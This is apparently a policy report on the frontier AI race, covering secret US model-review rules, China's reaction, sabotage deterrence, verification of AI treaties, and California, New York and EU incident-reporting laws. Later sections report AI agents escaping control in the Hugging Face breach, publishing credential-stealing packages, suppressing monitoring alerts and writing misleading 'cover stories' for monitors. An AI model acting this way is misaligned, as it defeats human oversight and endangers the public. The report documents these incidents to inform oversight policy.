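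*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* best fits the leading American developers, because they release models every few months, can test each other's products and can change their plans in response. Its main weakness is that it models only two firms. An agreement among five could fail because one of them cared less about disaster, and the others would have to decide whether to respond. In *Racing to the Precipice*, more competitors also raise the chance of disaster when capabilities are public, from 42% with two teams to 67% with five when e = 1 and µ = 2.

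The one-off models better describe two hostile governments, each secretly rushing to build a system it expects to be decisive. Neither would have time to respond after the other succeeded, so proof that they were nearly level could be very dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) suggests that the degree of hostility matters. In its model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader.

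Models in which risk-takers harm only themselves apply better to more ordinary failures, such as a faulty product that drives away its developer's customers and leads to lawsuits. They are a poor guide to an AI that escapes human control, because a careful developer would suffer as much as a careless one.

The same companies could move from one kind of race to another without any change in what they disclose. Larch may keep to an agreed pace for years because it expects Alder to respond if Larch cheats. If Larch comes to believe that its next model will be able to build all later models, a response that takes a year will no longer deter it. Reports that Alder is only weeks behind would then give Larch a reason to hurry, though they once reassured it that Alder was keeping to the agreement.

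## Why do governments keep what they learn secret, and how do rival states react?

Governments keep AI findings secret partly because an account of a successful test can help an attacker repeat it. In 2026 the US government withheld even its rules for reviewing new models, which left officials free to decide case by case. Rival states could see that the United States had something valuable but not how valuable it was. That gave them reasons to steal or threaten it, or to distrust any American offer to slow down.

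### Restrict, acquire or deny

A state that learns of a dangerous capability can restrict it for everyone, acquire it for its own agencies, or deny it to others. Suppose a new model can take over the control systems of power stations. A government could forbid its release, give it to an intelligence service, or let domestic power companies use it while barring foreigners. Governments often combine these responses. The draft order that Trump cancelled in May 2026, printed in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, would have helped federal agencies get frontier models. The June directive against Fable 5, as written, denied it to foreigners.

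Officials tend to ask whether anyone should sell a model if they think of it as a hazard, like a drug with side effects, but who has it if they think of it as a weapon. To officials who see a weapon, restricting the model looks like disarming while an enemy keeps its weapons, so acquiring it and denying it to others seem safer. Both work better in secret, since an agency that uses a model to break into foreign networks doesn't want its targets to know which flaws the model found.

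Treating AI as a weapon also moves decisions from legislatures to executive agencies. Presidents already control classification, export licensing and the intelligence services, and can use all three without a vote. Members of Congress may not know enough to object, and those who see classified evidence can't repeat it to voters. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) quotes Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, who wanted AI oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

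Some legislators would rather give the decision to the security agencies. The American AI Security Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make NSA review compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing a model. They could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline of 30 days, or 60 with an extension. Gottheimer argues that outside testers can't replace the NSA because they lack capacity and security clearances. The point about clearances is partly circular, since testers need them only because the government classifies the tests.

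### A framework that companies could read but not copy

By July 2026, US officials were deciding which organisations could use new models before the public. Anthropic and OpenAI had each chosen their own trusted partners, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme, Daybreak. CNBC's sources said both lists now needed government approval, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House called participation voluntary.

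OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 suggests that the companies didn't feel free to refuse. Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. News that the government had approved a broad release came on 8 July (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the approvals were opaque and "almost vibes-based", and that officials had hired none of the experts they needed (PYMNTS).

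De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that about 100 organisations had early access by August, and that the government had published no criteria for choosing them. Early access is valuable because a bank may be able to repair its software weeks before a competitor can, and a security company can sell what it learns.

The voluntary framework that Trump's June order called for was ready by the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classified the hacking benchmark and the threshold for review but not the framework, so many observers expected to read it. A White House official said the government wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

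On 4 August officials presented the final version of the White House's AI framework to a wider group of companies but let nobody scan or photograph it. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that companies have since had to rely largely on memory. At the same meeting, officials said they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Companies that hadn't been invited might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

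In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Two Democratic senators asked in October how much the industry had influenced it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes abuses of presidential power, sued on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. It wanted the framework, its legal basis and the names of participating companies (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

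The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal. The framework is a seven-page Word document. Another 28 records are mostly emails, sent between June and September, telling AI companies which partners could have a model early. The index therefore supports CNBC's account of July, although the government released it only to justify withholding the records.

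Leaks and the court documents together give a partial picture. Most of the leaked details come from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

| Question | What outsiders learned | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does the framework cover? | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | What either term means |
| Who reviews them? | Officials from several parts of the administration | How they reach a decision |
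| How long does a review last? | Up to 30 days | When the clock starts, and what happens when time runs out |
| Who gets early access? | Partners drawn from the companies' confidential customer lists | Their names, and why officials chose them |
| What is the legal authority? | The government pointed to one record, a draft order from May | What the draft says about it |

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This is convenient for developers, but the government may therefore learn about a model only after its developer has used it internally for months. One of the models in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased, and the framework has no process for telling the public about incidents that unreleased models cause.

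### Is the secrecy justified?

The best reason for secrecy is that test details can help attackers. A useful hacking test may include working attacks on real software, and publishing it would give those attacks to criminals. A foreign intelligence service could learn from a published result which American systems a model had broken into. A developer that knew the exact questions could also train its model to pass them without making it any safer.

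These reasons justify secrecy about the tests much better than secrecy about the rules. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) accepts that officials should withhold anything that could help a cyberattack, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. De Mooy points out that export rules for encryption long stated publicly how many bits a key could have before a product needed a licence, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Companies knew their obligations without foreign spies learning much from the number.

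An equivalent number for AI is harder to find. Several laws and bills use the amount of computing power used in training, which is easy to measure in advance. De Mooy treats this as only a first screen, because better algorithms or cheap additional training can make a model more dangerous without pushing it over the threshold. A description of hacking tasks might work better, with a review required for any model that can do them. The description would have to be precise enough for companies to apply but too vague to serve as a training target.

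The government's legal argument for withholding the framework is also a little odd, because it relies on an exemption that protects only properly classified information, and an official had implied in August that the framework was not classified. The government may have classified it later, or the official may have been speaking imprecisely. In its letter, the government warns of "grave damage to national security". By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on whether the exemption applied.

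Secrecy defeats much of the purpose of testing. Londoño argues that a government review should give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims, and that a hidden review leaves people relying on the word of the company and the White House. Outsiders can't tell who the evaluators are or whether they are competent. In an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) noted that it was unclear which models the framework covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

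Secrecy also makes favouritism easier. Conner works at the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, and its article gives two hypothetical examples. Officials could let the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. Or a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival his family had invested in. The article has no evidence that either has happened. But secrecy would make it hard for an honest official to prove that it hadn't, or for a company that passed a fair review to show that it hadn't bought approval.

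De Mooy proposes a maximum length for reviews, after which a developer could release its model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and gave their reasons. The government would also publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed and what it had decided. The Center for American Progress would let presidents restrict a model temporarily, but with compulsory disclosure and a right to go to court. Neither proposal requires publishing test questions.

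Secrecy can also leave Congress voting on programmes it knows little about. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) pointed out that Congress might have to decide by 30 September whether to renew legal protections that the government said were needed for Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for software flaws. The programme's terms were secret at the time.

The new Congress may force disclosure of some of this. Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas from January, and Senator Ed Markey joked that somebody would have to plant new forests to supply the paper (Lau and colleagues). The White House could still resist by claiming that the documents record confidential advice to the president.

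The administration has been more open about the companies' own promises. After a meeting on 3 December, it announced that the six signatories of September's accord would hire outside auditors by the end of the month and have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the White House statement. Under the accord, the auditors report to the companies' boards, so the public may learn only that an audit took place.

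### How China responded

China's government responded to Dario Amodei's September essay calling for slower AI development by criticizing what it said about China. Amodei wrote that slowing AI worldwide would need Chinese cooperation, but he also asked the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China and warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Two days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026).

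These remarks leave open whether China would slow down if America did. Chinese officials do seem worried about AI. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, had just called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. He also accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hold others back. If a rival asks a country to slow down and also wants to cut off its chips, the country may reasonably suspect that the slowdown is another way to deny it advanced AI. Amodei could reply that American companies can slow down only if their lead is secure.

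Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month and agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents, with another exchange due by November (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. Before the summit, Trump had said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. The channel could stop one side from mistaking the other's runaway agent for a deliberate attack. The White House did not announce any requirement for either country to reveal what its models can do.

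Chinese developers have to disclose a good deal, but mostly to officials. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion have had to file algorithm details with the Cyberspace Administration of China and submit a security assessment. A 2024 technical standard specifies a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Most of these risks concern what a chatbot might say, such as political subversion or discrimination, rather than whether it could escape from a test. The administration publishes the names of approved services but not their results. The 2023 rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so China's system has much the same gap for internal models as the American one.

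China may also have had little independent testing of dangerous capabilities, at least until recently. In 2025 it launched a counterpart to the British and American testing institutes, but *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the new institute's main job was to represent China abroad. It didn't appear to be set up to test frontier models.

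Another Chinese rule shows how a state can gain a capability by requiring companies to disclose what they know. Since 2021, companies that sell software or network equipment in China have had to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, found that the ministry's system shares these reports with bodies tied to the Ministry of State Security, which hacks foreign targets. If an American model finds thousands of flaws in products sold in China, the makers may have to report the flaws to the Chinese government before fixing them.

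Washington learns little about Chinese models from the American framework. The framework is voluntary and excludes open models, which anyone can download, and most of China's best models are open. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting the government's goodwill, and that China doesn't care about that (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Officials can download and test China's open models, but only once everyone else can too. The administration has therefore considered other measures to keep American companies from using Chinese models, including trade blacklists and an official warning.

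### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also respond to a rival's progress with force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, predict that no great power will let another build an AI that could dominate it, and that a threatened state will sabotage the project first. It might begin by spying, then covertly corrupt training runs, and finally bomb the data centre or attack its power supply. If every state knows this, none should risk a bid for dominance. The three call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

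Under this theory, a disclosure can lead to a shutdown that the developer's own government never ordered. Suppose a country would lose 100 if its rival's AI came to dominate it. Sabotage works half the time and has an expected cost of 20, mostly from the risk of war. If p is the chance that the rival's project will succeed, sabotage pays when

0.5 × 100 × p > 20, so when p is above 40%.

A leaked test result that raised p from 30% to 50% would therefore lead to an attack. But good evidence that the project was harmless could lower p and prevent an attack, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want rivals to be fairly open with each other. They also want governments to say clearly what would provoke sabotage and to build large data centres away from cities.

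One objection to deterrence is that states can't see the danger clearly enough. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that large data centres and chip purchases are poor guides to progress, because an advance in algorithms could come from a much smaller project. A state might therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Defenders can reply that deterrence doesn't need certainty, and that AI companies' security is weak enough for rivals to follow their progress.

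Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project is also less like nuclear deterrence than the name suggests. Nuclear states threaten to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas a state would have to sabotage an AI project before the project causes harm, on the basis of a forecast, and possibly against a nuclear-armed rival. The threat won't deter a government that doubts its rival would take that risk. If both sides believe the threat, each has a reason to act early, before the other's project becomes harder to reach.

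Sabotage may also only delay a project and make it more secret. In the example, if a country spread its training over many hidden sites, so that sabotage worked only a quarter of the time, the level of p that justifies an attack would rise from 40% to 80%. Iraq reacted similarly after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, starting a larger, secret nuclear weapons programme. An AI project might recover faster than a reactor, since a copy of a model's weights fits on ordinary storage devices.

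Simulation games offer some older evidence about how rivals behave under this kind of pressure. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players acted as governments and AI companies, usually American and Chinese, trying to build transformative AI. Theft of model weights or algorithms was among the most common events. Companies talked to governments about safety but often gave it low priority internally. Governments were usually still dealing with the effects of the previous generation of AI.

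Many of the races split into national blocs, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. That fits the prediction that states would use force, but not the hope that the threat of it would prevent a race. Players sometimes agreed to slow down and focus on safety, but they often deceived each other under these agreements. These findings are the recollections of the three people who ran the games, which they had designed partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks. Players also lose nothing when a simulated war breaks out, so they may have been more willing to fight than real leaders would be.

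In the real world, rivals may not need to break in to steal AI capabilities. Days before Amodei's essay, the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Even if a government hides its test results, a company that sells a model to the public gives rivals answers to train on.

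### Inspections that reveal too much

Because deception is so tempting, rivals that agree to limit AI will want to inspect each other. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why states seldom reach such agreements about weapons. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but what they see may also help their government attack it. When any inspection thorough enough to verify compliance would also leave the inspected state too vulnerable, both sides keep arming, even though they would be better off with an agreement.

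A much simpler calculation than theirs shows the problem. Suppose x is both the thoroughness of inspections and the chance that they catch a cheat. A state that cheats gains 6 if it succeeds and loses 4 if inspectors catch it. Each state gains 5 from the agreement but loses 10x because inspections expose its secrets.

- States comply only if 6(1 − x) ≤ 4x, so x must be at least 0.6.
- They accept inspection only if 10x ≤ 5, so x can be at most 0.5.

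No agreement is possible. If a new inspection method exposed only half as much, the loss would fall to 5x, and any x from 0.6 to 1 would allow an agreement, even without greater trust or goodwill.

Coe and Vaynman's cases include the Cold War, great-power rivalry between the world wars, and Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons that year but obstructed inspectors because it feared they would help its enemies plan an attack. The United States did use the inspections for spying. Iraq's obstruction left it unable to prove that it had largely disarmed, and an American-led coalition invaded in 2003 to remove weapons that no longer existed.

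This problem is acute for AI. To prove that it hasn't trained a forbidden model, a country might have to show inspectors its training code, model weights and data centre layouts. A rival could use the code and weights to copy the country's models, and the layouts would help it sabotage the data centres. A state that took the threats in *Superintelligence Strategy* seriously would have even more reason to keep inspectors out.

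Verification researchers are looking for methods that expose less. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are processing. The developer would keep a record of its training run, and inspectors would repeat parts of the run to check that they produced the same snapshots. If they did this on computers that both sides trusted, they could confirm, without taking away the model or its data, that the run had stayed within an agreed size. Governments would also have to track where advanced chips go, or a cheat could train on chips inspectors didn't know about.

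In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker (2023) compared verifying an AI treaty with nuclear inspections and concluded that it could become about as manageable. That depends on governments developing secure inspection methods and starting a partial system before they need a complete one. Both take time, so two countries that waited for an alarming disclosure before starting might want an agreement they couldn't check.

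Shavit's method checks how a developer trained a model, not what the model can do. A limit on hacking ability would address governments' fears more directly, but inspectors would have to run the model against realistic targets, and both countries would learn which attacks worked. Rivals may therefore find it easier to agree on limits to computing power, even though it is a less and less reliable measure of how dangerous a model is.

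## What do reporting laws reveal, and can the knowledge come too late?

Rival states don't yet inspect each other's AI, but California and the European Union already make developers report some of what they know, and New York will from January 2027. So far, the public has learned more from companies' own announcements and a state investigation than from these laws. The laws also deal mostly with models that already exist, which may be too late if the main danger lies in building the model at all.

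The United States has no federal equivalent. CNA found no broad duty to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour before it causes concrete harm. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it matters to investors. Since November 2026 that rule has applied to Anthropic but not to OpenAI. An incident could also endanger the public without affecting the share price.

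### Three reporting laws

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a summary of their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. About every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using models internally.

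All developers covered by SB 53 must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can write more detailed rules. The office will share enforcement with the state attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

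The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which sets specific deadlines. Signatories have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

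| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Who administers it | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
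| Protection for employees | Safety staff who warn officials or managers | None in the Act itself | General EU whistleblower law |

The American fines are tiny relative to the companies' revenue. Anthropic took in about $1 million every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue could face a European fine of 3%, or $900 million.

SB 53 protects employees who warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger. If the company punishes them, it has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so without the warning. But the protection covers only people whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A programmer without those duties who saw a model switch off its monitoring would have to rely on an older California law that protects reports of lawbreaking,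 and the model's behaviour might not break any law. SB 53 also doesn't protect employees who go to a newspaper.

The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, although New York's general labour law already protects employees who report a substantial danger to public health or safety. European law is broader than SB 53 and can protect people who go public, for example when the danger is imminent.

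### What the laws leave out

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident excludes many events that officials would want to know about. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" counts only if one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A model's deception to escape monitoring can count without any harm, but only if it shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that developers can't judge this with any confidence. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so SB 53 didn't cover it. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called that a mistake, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

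When an incident does qualify, the report needs only a date, the reason it qualifies, a plain description and a note of whether the model was in internal use. LawAI points out that SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. The office can share reports with the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but not with other developers whose models may have the same fault. The public will get only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so a model built for the military might be exempt from some of its requirements.

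The European definition has a different problem, because legislators wrote it for finished AI products. It covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, which would exclude most hacking. The Commission's guidelines and the Code add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds a court. The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, so a developer might not have to report an incident involving only internal models.

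OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, perhaps because a model it was about to release had also taken part. European officials thus received a report that no American law clearly required, and the AI Act lets them share it with their American counterparts. But OpenAI didn't report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages. Some of these tried to steal users' login details.

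LawAI wants California to require reports of events that anyone can recognise, such as a model getting past its developer's controls or attacking another company, even if they cause no harm. It also wants the state to make developers look for such incidents, since they can only report what they notice. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has said it learned that its agents had escaped only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

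### What enforcement has uncovered

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This is an allegation, not a ruling by the state.

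On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The first page of the complaint cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. Bonta wants fines of only $2,500 per violation from each defendant. But a court could also order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to surrender any profits from unlawful practices, which would be a much larger threat.

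OpenAI acknowledged to Bonta's investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27, according to the complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The two figures may use different definitions of an incident, but if they are comparable, the public had heard about only about a third of the cases. Bonta's office says it still doesn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

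OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major developer had found, and pointed to the detailed reports it had published since July. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that the complaint cites some of OpenAI's own findings, including an October report that its agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Other developers may decide that publishing such findings only helps the state sue them. A legal duty to report would make withholding them risky too, but only if it covered these findings, which SB 53 often doesn't.

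### A step towards restriction, or a substitute?

Supporters of SB 53 hoped it would lead to better laws. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the plan as starting with transparency and building the evidence for future regulation without freezing the technology. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, presents SB 53 as an answer to an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait.

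Some evidence suggests that a reporting law makes stricter rules easier to pass. Legislators can amend an existing law more easily than they can pass a new one. After the Hugging Face breach, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to SB 53, including a definition of critical incidents that would cover similar events. He also signed two bills to strengthen AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports. But the evidence that prompted these changes came from OpenAI's own announcement, not from reporting under SB 53.

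There is also evidence that reporting laws are what remains when stricter ones fail. In 2024, Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI had opposed it. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls SB 53 its "weaker sequel". In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to changes. The final version dropped outside audits and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, cut the original maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one by 90%.

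Newsom vetoed SB 1047 before SB 53 existed, so California's history doesn't show that transparency replaced stricter rules. New York is a better example because negotiators weakened a single bill, though Hochul might have vetoed the original. Reporting laws could still delay stricter rules in both states if legislators feel they have already dealt with AI.

Disclosure laws in other fields have often taken decades to become useful. Mary Graham described the history of American financial reporting in *Disclosure Dilemmas*, a 2023 essay for Harvard's Ash Center. The laws of 1933 and 1934 didn't standardise companies' reports and left out banks and railroads. Felix Frankfurter, an adviser to President Roosevelt, called the requirement "a modest first installment". Investors, accountants and rating agencies came to rely on the reports and wanted better ones, and Congress strengthened the rules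 after successive crises. Graham warns that many disclosure rules work less well, because companies influence what they must reveal, or because customers don't understand the information or have no safer product to buy.

Investors who dislike what they read in a company's financial reports can sell its shares, but nobody outside an AI developer can opt out of the risks from its internal models. Reports on those models therefore have to work mainly through officials. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) compares disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and finds that all four raise similar problems, such as deciding who in government should enforce the rules and by what technical standards. A government that chooses disclosure because it lacks the expertise for licensing will still need experts to read the reports. It could build expertise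 this way, but only if it hires enough people and lets them ask questions.

In June 2026 Dario Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the time for relying on transparency had passed. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form AI's dangers would take, so detailed rules would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that would produce evidence for more precise rules later. Because of Mythos, he came to believe that the risks had arrived and that governments should regulate AI models much as they regulate aircraft. SB 53 had been in force for only five months and hadn't yet produced its first annual summary.

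But Amodei still wanted governments to wait for evidence before imposing the strictest measures. He wrote that the most powerful AI might come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments might then need to be more aggressive. Waiting is sensible only if they will still be able to act once the evidence is clear.

### Models that stay inside the company

Developers publish most about the models they sell, which are often not their most capable. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described an internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release. The model seemed stronger than Mythos 5, and staff used it heavily for programming, running agents and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements.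 The company also raised its general estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low".

SB 53 and the European Code both call for some information about internal use but let the developer decide most of what to include. In April 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed a more specific list. Developers would reveal how an internal model relates to their released ones, how well it does on tests of AI research and programming, and how long it usually works without human steering. They would also say whether they had tried to make it fool its monitors, what they forbid staff to use it for, and roughly how many people have access. They could update their test scores every 90 days, or sooner if they introduced a major new model.

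Test scores will be the least useful part of this list if models keep becoming too capable for the tests to measure. Information about how a company uses its models may stay useful for longer. For example, if a company's agents start working alone for days instead of hours, officials can infer that the company trusts them with more, even if their test scores haven't changed. Outside inspection can also find problems that a company would not know to report. Charnock and colleagues cite a researcher from the evaluator METR who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

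In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in November why many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI think their companies' strongest internal models are unsafe to release. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' debates. According to these sources, some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Insiders disagreed about whether researchers could fix these problems. The sources are anonymous, but OpenAI's Sam Altman had already said that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios.

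After the report, Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear from these employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz said delaying action until 2027 was indefensible (IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*). An employee who testified to Congress would give lawmakers information that a company's quarterly summary to California might not contain.

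The companies have also debated keeping all future frontier models for internal use. This would stop criminals from using them through ordinary customer accounts, but the public could lose its main source of information about the most dangerous models. SB 53 requires a public risk summary only when a developer gives a new model to others, and the EU's law applies mainly to models on the market. A company that stopped releasing models would still have to give California its confidential summaries. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face breach, which mainly involved an internal model, supports this.

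### When restraint stops being possible

Governments may eventually want to restrain AI and find that they no longer can. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how this could happen, assuming that restraint would take the form of an international ban on training runs above a certain size, with all large groups of AI chips in monitored data centres. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, but running the finished model takes only a few. This makes it much easier to prevent a dangerous model from being built than to control one that already exists.

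Monitoring gets harder as chips spread. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the computing power is in fairly few large data centres, so governments could still track most of it. But smuggled chips leave no formal records, and governments may refuse to let rivals inspect military sites. A state that expects a ban also has a reason to stockpile chips first. Barnett thinks regaining control over chips after they had spread widely would be difficult but not impossible.

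More efficient training is worse because it is almost impossible to reverse. Estimates of how quickly it reduces the computing power needed for a given level of capability range from 3 times to 60 times a year. If either rate continued, the time needed for larger reductions would be:

| Reduction in computing power needed | At 3 times a year | At 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 7 months |
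| 100 times | 4.2 years | 13 months |
| 10,000 times | 8.4 years | 2.2 years |

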